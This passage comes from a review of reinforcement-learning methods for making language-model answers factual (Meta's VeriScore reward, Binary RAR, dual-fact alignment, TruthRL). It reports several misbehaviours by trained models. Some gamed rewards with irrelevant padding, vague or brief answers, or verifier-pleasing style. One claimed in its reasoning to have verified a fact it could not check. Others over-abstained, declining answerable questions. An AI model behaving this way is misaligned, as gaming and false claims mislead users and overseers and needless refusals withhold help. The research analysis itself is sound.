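| SFT, then GRPO: all three (0.01, 0.1) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO: all three (0.1, 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

DPO raised precision by 22.8 points and gave slightly more correct detail than the base model, but it won only 37.8% of the comparisons, 13 points below the SFT model's 51.0%. By the judge's assessment, DPO made the answers worse. This is probably the clearest case in the literature of factuality training damaging an assistant that already worked well. FLAME's factuality-only model won only 40.8%, but that was still an improvement on its own SFT starting point.

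Chen and colleagues present the model with a 54.4% win rate as their main result. Its precision is almost the same as the DPO model's, so fewer false claims need not mean worse answers. It made 23% more supported claims than the base model and about half as many unsupported ones. The total number of claims fell from about 46 to 40, so it didn't win by making more claims.

This model's detail weight is zero, so the headline result comes from a two-part reward. The version that uses all three parts, with the lower detail weight, gives 13% more supported claims, one point less precision and a win rate of 51.8%. Chen and colleagues regard both as reasonable choices.

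The paper's sample answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York illustrate the change. The base model's answer names a founder, gives an exact founding date in 1738, and lists the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as one of the hospital's psychiatrists. In the trained model's answer, the hospital began as an almshouse in 1736. This answer adds the street address and leaves out the founder and the number of emergency visits. It also contains filler, such as the remark that the hospital is "easily accessible to a large population". The trained model's chain of thought includes the claim that the address should be correct because "I've verified it before", although the model has no search tool and cannot have checked it.

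### What the relevance bonus changed

With precision as the only reward, GRPO won 43.5% of comparisons. Adding the detail term raised both precision and the number of supported claims, but the win rate fell to 36.9%. Chen and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the model had added general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Saying more usually means making more mistakes, but such statements are easy to get right, so they raise both precision and the number of supported claims.

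The relevance bonus stopped this and lowered precision by less than two points. When the detail weight was ten times higher, the problem returned, and the win rate fell to 45.7% even with the bonus. Judge models tend to favour long, detailed answers, but the win rate fell even though the answers contained 88% more supported claims than the base model's. This suggests that much of the extra material was irrelevant.

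The ablation also helps explain why GRPO had a higher win rate than DPO. Chen and colleagues credit both the reward and online training for GRPO's good result. But they chose the DPO pairs by precision and length alone, not relevance, so the two models in the main comparison had different training objectives as well as different training methods. The precision-only GRPO run is a closer match for DPO. Its win rate was 5.7 points higher than DPO's, and the relevance bonus added another 10.9. On these figures, the relevance bonus accounts for about two-thirds of the 16.6-point gap, and everything else, including online training, accounts for the remaining third.

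That split is rough because each figure comes from a single run and the length rule applied only to DPO. A DPO run with a relevance filter, similar to FLAME's filter for instruction following, would have been the natural test.

### Dual-fact alignment: a checklist of what the model can say

Another way to keep answers on topic is to specify in advance some facts that a good answer should contain. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company Baidu, does this with a method called dual-fact alignment. Its two signals are a checklist of facts for each question and a model that estimates whether a claim is true.

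To make the checklists, they sample eight answers to each question from the base model, split them into claims and check every claim against Wikipedia. They keep the supported claims and remove duplicates and trivial items, which leaves about 11 facts per question for the 14-billion-parameter model. Every fact on a checklist therefore appeared in at least one of the base model's own answers. They also train the truthfulness model on the supported and refuted claims, so that it can classify new claims without a search. On a balanced test set, it classified about 83% of claims correctly.

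During training, a verifier marks each checklist item as consistent with the new answer, contradicted by it or missing. With *n*₊, *n*₋ and *n*₀ for these counts, and *t* for the average truthfulness score of all the answer's claims, the main part of the reward is

$$R=\tfrac14\cdot\frac{n_+}{n_++n_-+n_0}+\tfrac14\cdot\frac{n_+}{n_++n_-}+\tfrac12\,t$$

The reward also includes smaller terms for general quality, length and format. Suppose an answer gets seven of 11 checklist facts right, contradicts one and omits three, and its claims have an average truthfulness of 0.9. It scores 0.16 + 0.22 + 0.45 = 0.83. An off-topic answer that covers none of the checklist gets 0 for the first two terms, so even with a truthfulness of 0.98 it scores 0.49. The answer about immigration law would also score poorly because it contains hardly any facts about Wildes, even if no judge noticed that it was irrelevant.

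Li and colleagues also trained the same model with DPO and GRPO under different criteria, a comparison the Meta paper doesn't include. They started from a 14B Qwen model trained to reason by imitating R1. The win rates in the table appear to be against that starting model. Recall is VeriScore's completeness term, with *K* set to 64.

| Further training | LongFact: precision | LongFact: recall | LongFact: win rate | Factory: win rate |
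|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 40.3% | – | – |
| DPO, precision only | 76.5% | 40.7% | 47.2% | 44.4% |
| DPO, dual-fact reward | 77.9% | 43.2% | 56.9% | 52.4% |
| GRPO, precision only | 78.0% | 40.6% | 29.6% | 30.2% |
| GRPO, precision and number of claims | 75.7% | 65.2% | 70.3% | 61.5% |
| GRPO, dual-fact reward | 78.3% | 66.8% | 79.3% | 66.5% |

Online training did worse than DPO when precision was the only criterion, which is the opposite of what Chen and colleagues found. It did much better with the fuller reward. DPO changed the model only slightly in either case, while GRPO changed it a lot, in a direction that depended on the reward. I would not generalise from one set of runs, but this fits the Meta ablation, where GRPO's win rate ranged from 36.9% to 54.4% depending on the reward terms.

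The win rates call for some caution because the judge, GPT-4.1, ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, which favours any method that makes answers fuller. A plain reward for the number of claims raised the win rate on LongFact from 29.6% to 70.3%, whereas a similar term lowered the win rate in the Meta experiments, where the judge compared how well answers followed the instruction. When Li and colleagues trained directly from the base model, answers grew from about 100 tokens to 700, and much of the 94.6% win rate over that base model must come from length.

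They also applied the method to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model that answers without a chain of thought. Precision on LongFact rose from 78.8% to 80.8% and recall from 41.2% to 68.6%, so at least some of these gains do not depend on reasoning. Chen and colleagues did not train a version of their model that answers directly, so it is hard to say how much the chain of thought contributed to their result.

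The checklist limits what training can achieve. If none of the eight sampled answers contains a true fact about an obscure person, the checklist will be empty. Li and colleagues accept this because they want the model to express what it already knows, not learn new facts. They also acknowledge that the model's knowledge may be wrong, so they check the claims against Wikipedia before training.

### Automatic judges and factual prompts

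Chen and colleagues did not have people check their results, citing the cost, and neither VeriScore nor GPT-4o is a substitute for human readers. To reduce the risk that the model had merely learned to score well with one checker, they used different language models for training and testing. Llama-3.3-70B extracted and verified claims during training, while the original VeriScore models did so in the final test. The 8B Llama model awarded the relevance bonus, and GPT-4o measured the win rate. This guards against the quirks of a particular model, but not against weaknesses in the procedure itself, such as its bias towards claims that are easy to find with a search engine.

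The paper concludes that training did not degrade general instruction following, but it tested this only on the six factual test sets. GPT-4o judged the responses with AlpacaEval's prompt, but not on AlpacaEval's full range of instructions. The trained model won 54.4% of comparisons on average, with 65.2% on LongFact and 59.8% on biographies, but only 47.1% on Factory, a set of especially hard questions. On the 241 factual prompts from AlpacaFarm, which are closest to what users ordinarily ask, it won 50.4%, which is about even and far above DPO's 32.5%. The paper did not test stories, emails or checkable constraints such as word limits, and all the training questions asked for facts.

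Other groups have so far only partly confirmed Meta's results. *Only Say What You Know* trained four models with a VeriScore reward based on the Meta paper and scored them on precision and completeness combined. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 61.5 to 68.0, but Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B each lost about half a point, and Qwen3-14B gained less than two. Rewarding only error-free answers, which Chen and colleagues did not test, gave similar results. The paper's own method did better on all four models. It trains a model to label each step of its reasoning as reliable or unreliable and to base the answer on the reliable steps.

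*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) also lists the Meta model as a baseline, with a precision of 79.4% on LongFact and 47.1% on biographies. These figures match those that Chen and colleagues published, so they are probably not a new measurement. For the untrained model, Liu and Wang report 74.5% and 45.7%, far above the 60.0% and 25.9% in the Meta paper. If, as seems likely, both groups started from the same Llama model, the difference comes from how they measured precision. Comparing the Meta model's scores with Liu and Wang's figures for the untrained model removes most of the apparent gain.

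Liu and Wang make relevance a requirement instead of giving a bonus for it. In the last stage of their training, an answer that fails an automatic relevance check scores −1, however accurate it is. Otherwise, the answer gains 0.4 for each supported claim and loses 0.6 for each unsupported one, so adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being supported. Under this rule, the answer with 30 of 40 claims supported would score 6, and the off-topic answer with 50 of 52 would score −1 if the check recognised it as off-topic.

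## Binary retrieval-augmented reward: one point only for an error-free answer

Meta's reward needed a relevance bonus because precision gives partial credit, which a model can earn with true but irrelevant statements. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (first released in October 2025, then at ICML 2026) removes partial credit by using a binary retrieval-augmented reward, or Binary RAR. An answer earns 1 if nothing in it contradicts web pages about the topic, and 0 otherwise. The researchers also tested the trained models on ten benchmarks of general ability, including AlpacaEval and IFEval, which none of the earlier experiments reported side by side.

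### From a prompt to a 1 or a 0

The training prompts come from WildChat. The researchers used GPT-4.1 to pick out those that call for checkable facts, then ran a Google search for each one and stored up to ten pages. They discarded prompts with fewer than three reliable pages. They did all of this before training, so searches didn't slow the training run.

During training, each answer goes through these steps:

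1. A program divides the stored pages into passages of 512 tokens and picks eight of them with BM25, a standard word-matching method.
2. A verifier, the open model Qwen3-32B, reads the prompt, the answer and the passages, and looks for contradictions such as a wrong date, name or cause.
3. The verifier gives a brief reason and a score of 1 or 0.

The verifier's instructions say that leaving something out is not an error. Nor is a claim that the passages don't mention.

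An all-or-nothing reward probably couldn't work on long answers if unsupported claims counted as errors, rather than only contradicted ones. Suppose each claim in a 40-claim answer independently had a 55% chance of being supported and a 2.8% chance of being contradicted, the rates Song and colleagues measured. The chance that the pages support all 40 claims would be practically zero, while the chance that they contradict none would be 0.972⁴⁰, or about 32%. These figures are rough because real errors cluster.

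Training uses GRPO with eight sampled answers per prompt, so the model learns nothing from a prompt if all eight earn 0. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a severe case, in which only 21 of 6,000 medical answers scored above zero under a pass/fail reward. An answer with a rubric score of 0.92 earned the same zero as a useless one.

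### Why partial credit is easier to game

An answer with eight supported claims and two false ones has a precision of 0.8. If the model adds ten safe statements about the general subject, precision rises to 18/20, or 0.9, even though both errors remain. The binary reward for the longer answer is still 0, provided the verifier catches at least one error. The model has to remove or correct the false claims to earn anything. After that, another true statement adds nothing to the reward and brings a small risk of losing it.

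The researchers found two problems with models trained on a VeriScore reward. The models added true but irrelevant information, as Meta's early model did with immigration law, and they made statements so general that they could hardly be wrong.

They also tried three rewards that lie between VeriScore and Binary RAR:

- **The share of claims that the evidence does not contradict.** The model drifted towards true but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. Leniency towards unverifiable claims is therefore not enough without the all-or-nothing rule.
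- **A score of 1 if VeriScore is at least 0.5.** This is binary too, but it still harmed general quality. Padding still works under such a rule, since an answer with four of ten claims supported can reach the threshold by adding two safe ones.
- **A rating from 0 to 10 by the same verifier.** The model learned to write in styles that the verifier rated highly.

With binary RAR, a model can still easily raise its reward by saying less. If each claim has a 3% chance of contradicting a source, an answer with 30 claims earns the point about 40% of the time, and one with ten claims about 74%. The KL penalty experiments in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* show that models can cheat by giving vaguer or shorter answers, although the paper's summary for general readers says they can't.

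### What the KL penalty has to do

The paper offers a theoretical argument that Binary RAR makes answers with errors less likely and leaves the distribution of error-free answers alone. One can see why from the solution to the reward objective that Rafailov and colleagues start from, in which the best model multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(*r*/β) and then rescales. With a reward of 1 or 0, every error-free answer gets the same factor. For any two error-free answers *y* and *y*′,

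$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{*}(y'\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}$$

If the original model was twice as likely to give one error-free answer as another, the ideal trained model is too. On a prompt where no answer could contradict anything, such as a request for a poem, every answer earns 1 and the ideal trained model is the same as the original. A continuous reward doesn't preserve these relative probabilities, because it favours answers with even a slightly higher share of supported claims.

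This is a good argument for the binary reward, but training can still make answers shorter, because error-free answers tend to be shorter in the first place. Suppose the original model gives a 30-claim answer 80% of the time and a 10-claim answer 20% of the time, with a 3% risk of error in each claim. About 31% of its error-free answers are then short ones. The ideal trained model keeps the proportions among error-free answers unchanged, so it would give the short answer about 31% of the time instead of 20%.

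Actual training can go much further in that direction. With β at 0.001, the model learned to write brief, uninformative answers, which lowered both the hallucination rate and the AlpacaEval win rate. With β at 0.003, its answers stayed informative. The formula does not predict this difference. The factor exp(1/β) is so large at either setting that both ideal models would make no errors and would choose among error-free answers in the same proportions. Presumably neither run gets close to the ideal, and the penalty matters because it limits how far the model drifts during training. The model can easily learn to be brief, because brevity helps a little on almost every factual prompt.

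The same penalty also has to stop the model from declining every question, because "I don't know" contradicts no web page and so gets full marks. On short questions, the rule explicitly gives 1 for a correct answer or an admission of uncertainty and 0 for a wrong answer. A model that always declined would get a perfect score, which is why some other methods reward a correct answer more than an abstention. According to the researchers, this didn't happen because the original model already answers some questions correctly, and continuing to do so is the smallest change that earns the reward.

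The results for Qwen3-8B fit this explanation. After training, it declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a set of short questions about well-known and obscure subjects. Wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8% of all questions, while correct answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. On GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, it declined 27.5% of the questions, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 49.4% to 60.9%. When the researchers forced it to answer every question, it did as well as before on both sets, so it had not forgotten the facts.

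### Results on Qwen3-8B

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, two small reasoning models, and compared Binary RAR with four alternatives. SFT and DPO used the original model's own answers, selected using VeriScore. The other two alternatives were online runs, one with a continuous VeriScore reward and the other with a language model's rating of general quality as the reward. The table gives the results for the 8B model. The long-form rate is an average over biographies and WildHallucinations, a set of questions about real and often obscure things. The short-form rate is the share of wrong answers on PopQA and GPQA.

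| Training of Qwen3-8B | Long-form hallucination | Short-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | IFEval | Average of ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 | 18.7 | 87.2 | 61.6 |
| SFT | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 | 17.4 | 86.9 | 61.2 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 | 18.3 | 84.5 | 61.2 |
| Online, general quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 | 18.0 | 82.2 | 60.6 |
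| Online, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 | 14.9 | 88.7 | 59.6 |
| Online, Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 | 17.9 | 85.2 | 62.2 |

Binary RAR cut long-form hallucination by 24.4 points, or 39% in relative terms, and short-form hallucination by 54%. DPO cut the long-form rate by only 8.5 points. Most of this 15.9-point gap seems to come from online training, because the VeriScore run, which used a similar signal to DPO, closed 12.8 points of it. The binary reward closed the remaining 3.1 points. It made a larger difference on the 4B model, where it cut the long-form rate from 46.9% to 37.7%.

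The long-form test also favoured the VeriScore run, because the VeriScore reward used the same prompts to extract and verify claims. That model was therefore trained on nearly the same measure used to test it. Binary RAR was trained without those prompts and still scored better, which makes it less likely that its gain comes from reward hacking.

On biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Incorrect or unsupported claims therefore fell from about 21 to 5. This is a much better result than FactTune-MC's, whose gain in precision came partly from dropping correct claims. It is also slightly surprising, because the reward penalises only contradictions, so the model could have filled its biographies with invented claims too obscure for any web page to contradict. It seems to have learned to leave out doubtful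 claims in general, perhaps because it cannot tell which of them a web page will cover.

The paper's example is a question about American states named after royalty. The original model gives false information about Connecticut and Rhode Island. The trained model avoids those errors and adds other states that fit the question.

### AlpacaEval and IFEval disagree

Training with the VeriScore reward lowered Qwen3-8B's AlpacaEval score by 12.5 points, far more than chance could explain with 805 prompts. Its Arena-Hard score also fell. Yet the same model had the highest IFEval score in the table, 1.5 points higher than before training.

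The general quality rating had the opposite effect. It left AlpacaEval about where it was and lowered IFEval by 5 points on the 8B model. On the 4B model, IFEval fell by almost 12 points while AlpacaEval rose slightly:

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Long-form hallucination | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 41.7 | 12.6 | 86.1 |
| SFT | 63.8% | 41.2 | 8.2 | 82.6 |
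| DPO | 58.7% | 39.6 | 11.0 | 81.9 |
| Online, general quality rating | 68.1% | 42.3 | 11.5 | 74.3 |
| Online, VeriScore | 46.9% | 38.4 | 11.7 | 86.0 |
| Online, Binary RAR | 37.7% | 43.0 | 12.5 | 84.7 |

IFEval alone would not have shown the harm from the VeriScore reward, and AlpacaEval alone would not have shown the harm from the quality rating. Most other studies use at most one of the two benchmarks, so they could have missed similar harm.

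The VeriScore result is fairly easy to explain. A vague answer can still have three paragraphs, avoid commas and stay under 400 words, so it passes IFEval's automatic checks, but AlpacaEval's judge scores it low because it doesn't help much. The quality rating is harder to explain. In one of the paper's examples, the rating model raised an answer's score by only 0.1 after the researchers corrected its factual error, which suggests that it mainly rewards coverage and elaboration. A model that has learned to elaborate may well exceed a word limit or add an introduction when the user asked for only JSON. IFEval scores broken down by type of constraint would show whether this happened.

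The size of the AlpacaEval loss is uncertain. With VeriScore, the 4B model lost only 3.3 points, about a quarter of the 8B model's loss, and each figure seems to come from a single run.

### Did training leave instruction following intact?

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* reports that Binary RAR reduces hallucination without degrading instruction following, mathematics or code. The scores support this for mathematics and code. The 8B model improved on all four benchmarks in those areas, and the 4B model lost no more than a point on any of them.

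The case is weaker for instruction following. The 8B model's average across ten benchmarks rose from 61.6 to 62.2, mostly because of gains on the reasoning test BBH (4.0 points) and a coding test (2.6 points). But all three instruction-following scores fell, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard by 0.8 points each and IFEval by 2.0. On the 4B model, AlpacaEval rose by 1.3 points and IFEval fell by 1.4.

Any one of these changes could be due to chance, since an IFEval score near 86% has a standard error of about 1.5 points if we treat its 541 prompts as a random sample. But nine of the ten trained models in the two tables scored lower on IFEval than the model they started from, so further training of this kind seems more likely than not to cause a small loss. Binary RAR's loss is smaller than DPO's in both cases, but it would be more accurate to report little degradation than no degradation.

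The AlpacaEval result is more convincing. The 8B model's answers became shorter, but its raw win rate barely changed, from 59.4% to 59.3%. Since AlpacaEval's judge tends to favour longer answers, the shorter ones can't have lost much that counts towards a win.

These results are less secure than they look, partly because the researchers considered the AlpacaEval win rate when choosing the strength of the KL penalty. A penalty a third as strong would have produced a model that fails the same test. A developer applying the method to another model would have to find the right strength again, and would need a benchmark like AlpacaEval to notice a wrong one.

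They also stopped the VeriScore run at 1,000 steps, half the usual length, because longer training lowered its scores on the general benchmarks. Stopping early helped the model's AlpacaEval score, which still fell by 12.5 points, but it may have left the model with a higher hallucination rate than longer training would have.

The VeriScore reward in this comparison has no relevance term, so Binary RAR has beaten only a version of the continuous reward that Meta had already found inadequate. A comparison with the full reward would be more informative, though that reward may also have problems. When Amatya and colleagues repeated the training with it, 36% of the model's biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the prompt. They used only a tenth of the original amount of training, so their result is weak evidence of how the method performs with full training.

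The detailed results cover only the two Qwen3 models. The conference abstract mentions tests on "multiple widely used models" but gives figures only for Qwen3-8B. Larger models make fewer errors to begin with and can follow more complicated instructions, so the reduction in errors and any loss in instruction following could both be different for them.

### Retests in 2026

The independent evidence so far is mixed. *Only Say What You Know*, which retested Meta's VeriScore reward on four models, also trained those models with Binary RAR. The scores are VeriScore's F₁, which measures completeness as well as accuracy.

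| Model | Before | VeriScore reward | Binary RAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

In the retest, binary RAR had no measurable effect on Qwen3-8B, the model behind the original paper's headline result. Its score on biographies went from 39.9 to 40.1. The score's inclusion of completeness doesn't explain this. In the original experiment, the number of correct claims per biography stayed the same while the total number of claims fell by more than half. With *K* at 26, Song and colleagues' value for biographies, those averages imply a rise in F₁ from about 0.31 to 0.43.

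The VeriScore reward also failed to improve Qwen3-8B in the retest, although it had cut the hallucination rate by a third in the original. This suggests that the retest differed in some way that affected both rewards, such as shorter training or a stronger KL penalty, rather than that the binary reward in particular failed. The binary reward was also a baseline in a competing paper, whose researchers had little reason to tune it. Still, no one else has yet reproduced the large gains on Qwen3-8B.

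*From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) criticises all-or-nothing rewards most directly. It compares a strict reward, which gives 1 only if an answer contains no unsupported or contradictory sentence, with softer rewards that use a checklist of what a good answer to each question should cover. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash drafted the checklists, and a third model merged them.

In the table, "grounded" means that an answer has no unsupported or contradictory sentences. The creative-writing figure is a win rate against a fixed opponent on prompts from Arena-Hard. The reward in the last row of each group is 50% grounding, 40% checklist coverage and 10% relevance.

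| Model and reward | Grounded answers | Checklist coverage | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 21.4% | 45.9% | 20.8% |
| Strict reward | 41.2% | 33.4% | 10.8% |
| Strict reward plus detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 20.6% |
| Grounding, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 29.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, untrained | 20.6% | 36.4% | 4.6% |
| Strict reward | 51.2% | 16.3% | 1.6% |
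| Strict reward plus detail and relevance | 49.6% | 22.3% | 2.4% |
| Grounding, checklist and relevance | 38.2% | 46.1% | 5.8% |

The strict reward roughly doubled the share of grounded answers in both models, but their answers covered less of the required content. The models also did much worse at creative writing, where grounding hardly matters. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers became shorter within a few training steps, and the researchers had to add a penalty for very short ones.

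Much of the fall in coverage on Qwen3-4B may not be an effect of the strict reward. About 70% of it comes from one of the four tests, biographies written without a source text, where coverage fell from 39% to about 4% under every reward, even one that measured only coverage. This suggests that the researchers tested the untrained model differently from the trained ones. Coverage did not fall on LongFact, but it fell clearly on questions with a supplied document, from 60% to 43%, and in the DeepSeek model it fell on all four tests.

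The strict reward differs from Binary RAR in ways that should push a model towards saying less, so these results don't contradict the original paper. It fails an answer for a single unsupported sentence, which makes any obscure detail a risk even if it is true. Wang and colleagues also list no KL penalty among their training settings. If they used none, no such penalty discouraged their models from giving the short, empty answers that Binary RAR also produced when its KL penalty was too weak.

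The last row in each group may be the more useful result for a developer. Compared with the untrained model, a model trained on that reward gave more complete answers, wrote better stories and was grounded more often, though its gain in grounding was much smaller than with the strict reward. This reward also requires a checklist for every training question.

Amatya and colleagues did not include binary RAR among the five methods they retested in October 2026, but one of their results is a reason for caution about claims that factuality training does not reduce helpfulness. They retrained FLAME's four 70B models and confirmed the gain in factuality, but the win rate against the baseline was 37.7%, compared with the 51.2% that Lin and colleagues had reported. Amatya and colleagues had to use open reward models, because Lin and colleagues had not released theirs, and a different judge, because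 the original had been retired. These substitutions may explain part of the difference. Even so, a finding of no loss in helpfulness seems harder to replicate than a gain in factuality.

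## TruthRL: rewarding a model for saying it does not know

Binary RAR gives "I don't know" the maximum reward and relies on the KL penalty to keep the model answering. A reward can instead score abstention below a correct answer but above a wrong one. The size of the penalty for wrong answers then determines how confident the model should be before it answers.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring teaches guessing

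In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different wrong dates, so it both hallucinated and failed to follow the instruction.

Kalai and his co-authors, most of whom work at OpenAI, attribute hallucination to the way developers grade models. Most tests give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model's chance of being right is *p*, a guess scores *p* on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing scores higher however small *p* is. A model that guesses someone's birthday at random, for example, has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point.

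Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. The first abstains on the remaining 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets ten of them right and scores 70, but also gives users 30 false answers. A developer who selects or trains models by this score will end up with the second model.

The same paper explains why pre-training leaves some facts that a model can only guess. To produce valid statements, a model must in effect be able to tell valid statements from invalid ones. Kalai and colleagues prove that its rate of false output is at least roughly twice its error rate at telling them apart. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a pre-trained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

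They want the field to change how it scores its main benchmarks. They think adding more hallucination tests would not be enough, because most tests would still reward guessing. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a talk on the same work, Vempala proposes +1 for a right answer, 0 for expressing uncertainty and a negative score for an error. In its post about the paper, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT still hallucinates and claims that GPT-5, then its newest main model, does so significantly less.

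### The answering threshold

Let a wrong answer cost *c* points. Answering then earns *p* − *c*(1 − *p*) on average, and abstaining earns 0. Answering is the better choice when

$$p-c(1-p)>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

If the penalty for an error is one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a three-point penalty and 90% with a nine-point penalty. A developer could in principle choose a low penalty for a trivia game and a high one for medical questions.

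*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026; first released in September 2025) uses this scheme as a training reward with *c* = 1, so a right answer earns +1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. The paper compares this with a binary reward that gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for everything else. Under GRPO, the binary reward is equivalent to scoring 1 and 0, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the difference.

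The table works through a group of four sampled responses to one question.

| Response | Binary reward | Binary advantage | Ternary reward | Ternary advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | +1 | +1.73 | +1 | +1.51 |
| "I don't know" | −1 | −0.58 | 0 | +0.30 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |
| Wrong | −1 | −0.58 | −1 | −0.90 |

With the binary reward, training makes the abstention less likely by exactly as much as it does each error. With the ternary reward, training makes the abstention somewhat more likely, but by much less than it does the right answer.

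If the group had two right answers and one wrong one, the abstention's advantage would be −0.30. In general, the advantage is positive when wrong answers outnumber right ones in the group and negative when the reverse is true, so the threshold is again 50%. The table shows that a group containing both an abstention and a correct answer doesn't always discourage abstention, although Wei and colleagues describe such groups as doing so.

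### What TruthRL achieved

Wei and colleagues, mostly at Meta and the University of Virginia, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. They tested the models on CRAG and three other question sets (Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue), with and without retrieval. Their main measure, truthfulness, is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

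One baseline is R-Tuning, a form of SFT. It samples 256 answers to each training question, and if none is right, it makes "I don't know" the target answer. The table gives averages over the four test sets for Llama with retrieval.

| Training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | −16.4 |
| SFT on the known answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0.0% | −17.8 |
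| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | −8.7 |
| GRPO, binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 4.5 |
| GRPO, ternary reward (TruthRL) | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 25.6 |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by about two-thirds and raised right answers by almost seven points. The binary reward produced the most right answers, but the model trained with it almost completely stopped abstaining, as Kalai and colleagues' argument predicts.

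TruthRL raised the share of right answers in only one of the four combinations of model and retrieval setting. In the other three, it lowered that share slightly, by between one and four points. The share of wrong answers fell sharply in all four. For Llama on CRAG with retrieval, the share of wrong answers was similar under three different judge models, ranging from 18.2% to 20.2%.

Online training made a large difference. DPO left Llama's average share of wrong answers at 51.1%. Repeating DPO with new preference pairs lowered it to 31.7% after three rounds, but a fourth round raised it to 42.8%.

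The researchers also varied the reward for abstaining, using Llama on CRAG. With a reward of −0.5, the model abstained on 15.4% of questions and got 26.9% wrong. With a reward of +0.5, it abstained on 33.7% and got 15.8% wrong, but it answered only 50.5% correctly, compared with 56.6% under the neutral reward. A variant that gave abstention +1 on questions the model had failed 256 times before training did worse than the plain ternary reward. The researchers suspect this is because the list of such questions stays fixed while the model changes.

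The paper's comparison with commercial models allows a rough check on OpenAI's claim about GPT-5. Across the same four test sets, GPT-5 answered 28.3% of questions wrongly, compared with 32.7% for o3, OpenAI's earlier reasoning model. That is a fairly modest improvement on these questions.

### Declining questions the model could answer

A user who asks a question wants an answer if the model has one. A model that abstains when it could have answered therefore fails to follow the instruction, even though abstaining does not raise its hallucination rate.

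Some of TruthRL's abstentions are of this kind. The binary-reward model answered 52.2% of questions correctly and TruthRL 44.4%, so TruthRL gave about eight fewer right answers per hundred questions, but also 29 fewer wrong ones. By these figures, TruthRL is better if a wrong answer does at least 0.27 times as much harm as a right answer does good. A user who can easily check each answer might reasonably prefer the binary-reward model.

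R-Tuning can make a model decline most of the questions it could otherwise answer. When Wei and colleagues tested their Llama models on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the untrained model solved 83.0% of the problems. The R-Tuning model declined 91.3% and solved only 2.4%. TruthRL solved 84.6% and declined 2.7%, so its abstention on factual questions did not carry over to mathematics. That is reassuring, but GSM8K is the only test outside factual questions, and it does not measure whether the model became more likely to refuse to write a story or give advice.

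TruthRL fails if the checker is too crude. Llama trained with a rule-based checker instead of a language-model checker gave wrong answers to only 3.6% of CRAG questions, but its truthfulness was −3.6, so it got essentially none right and abstained on about 96%. A rule-based checker probably rejects many correct answers because of their wording. If it rejects enough of them, abstaining earns more reward than answering.

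A refusal can deprive the user of more useful information when the question calls for a long answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, rewarded short responses with 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a refusal and 0 for an error. By the same reasoning as before, answering earns more on average than refusing when the chance of being right is above 10%. The trained Qwen3-4B got 28.9% of TriviaQA questions wrong, down from 65.9%, and its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. But it refused about 30% of FActScore's biography prompts, where the user might have been happy with two or three reliable sentences.

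The share of its biographies without errors rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but this measure counts a refusal as error-free, so refusals probably account for about two-thirds of the 44.2%. Another model's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell sharply in the first 40 training steps, while its right answers increased noticeably only later. Learning to decline seems to be much easier for a model than learning to answer better.

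### How training can collapse into constant abstention

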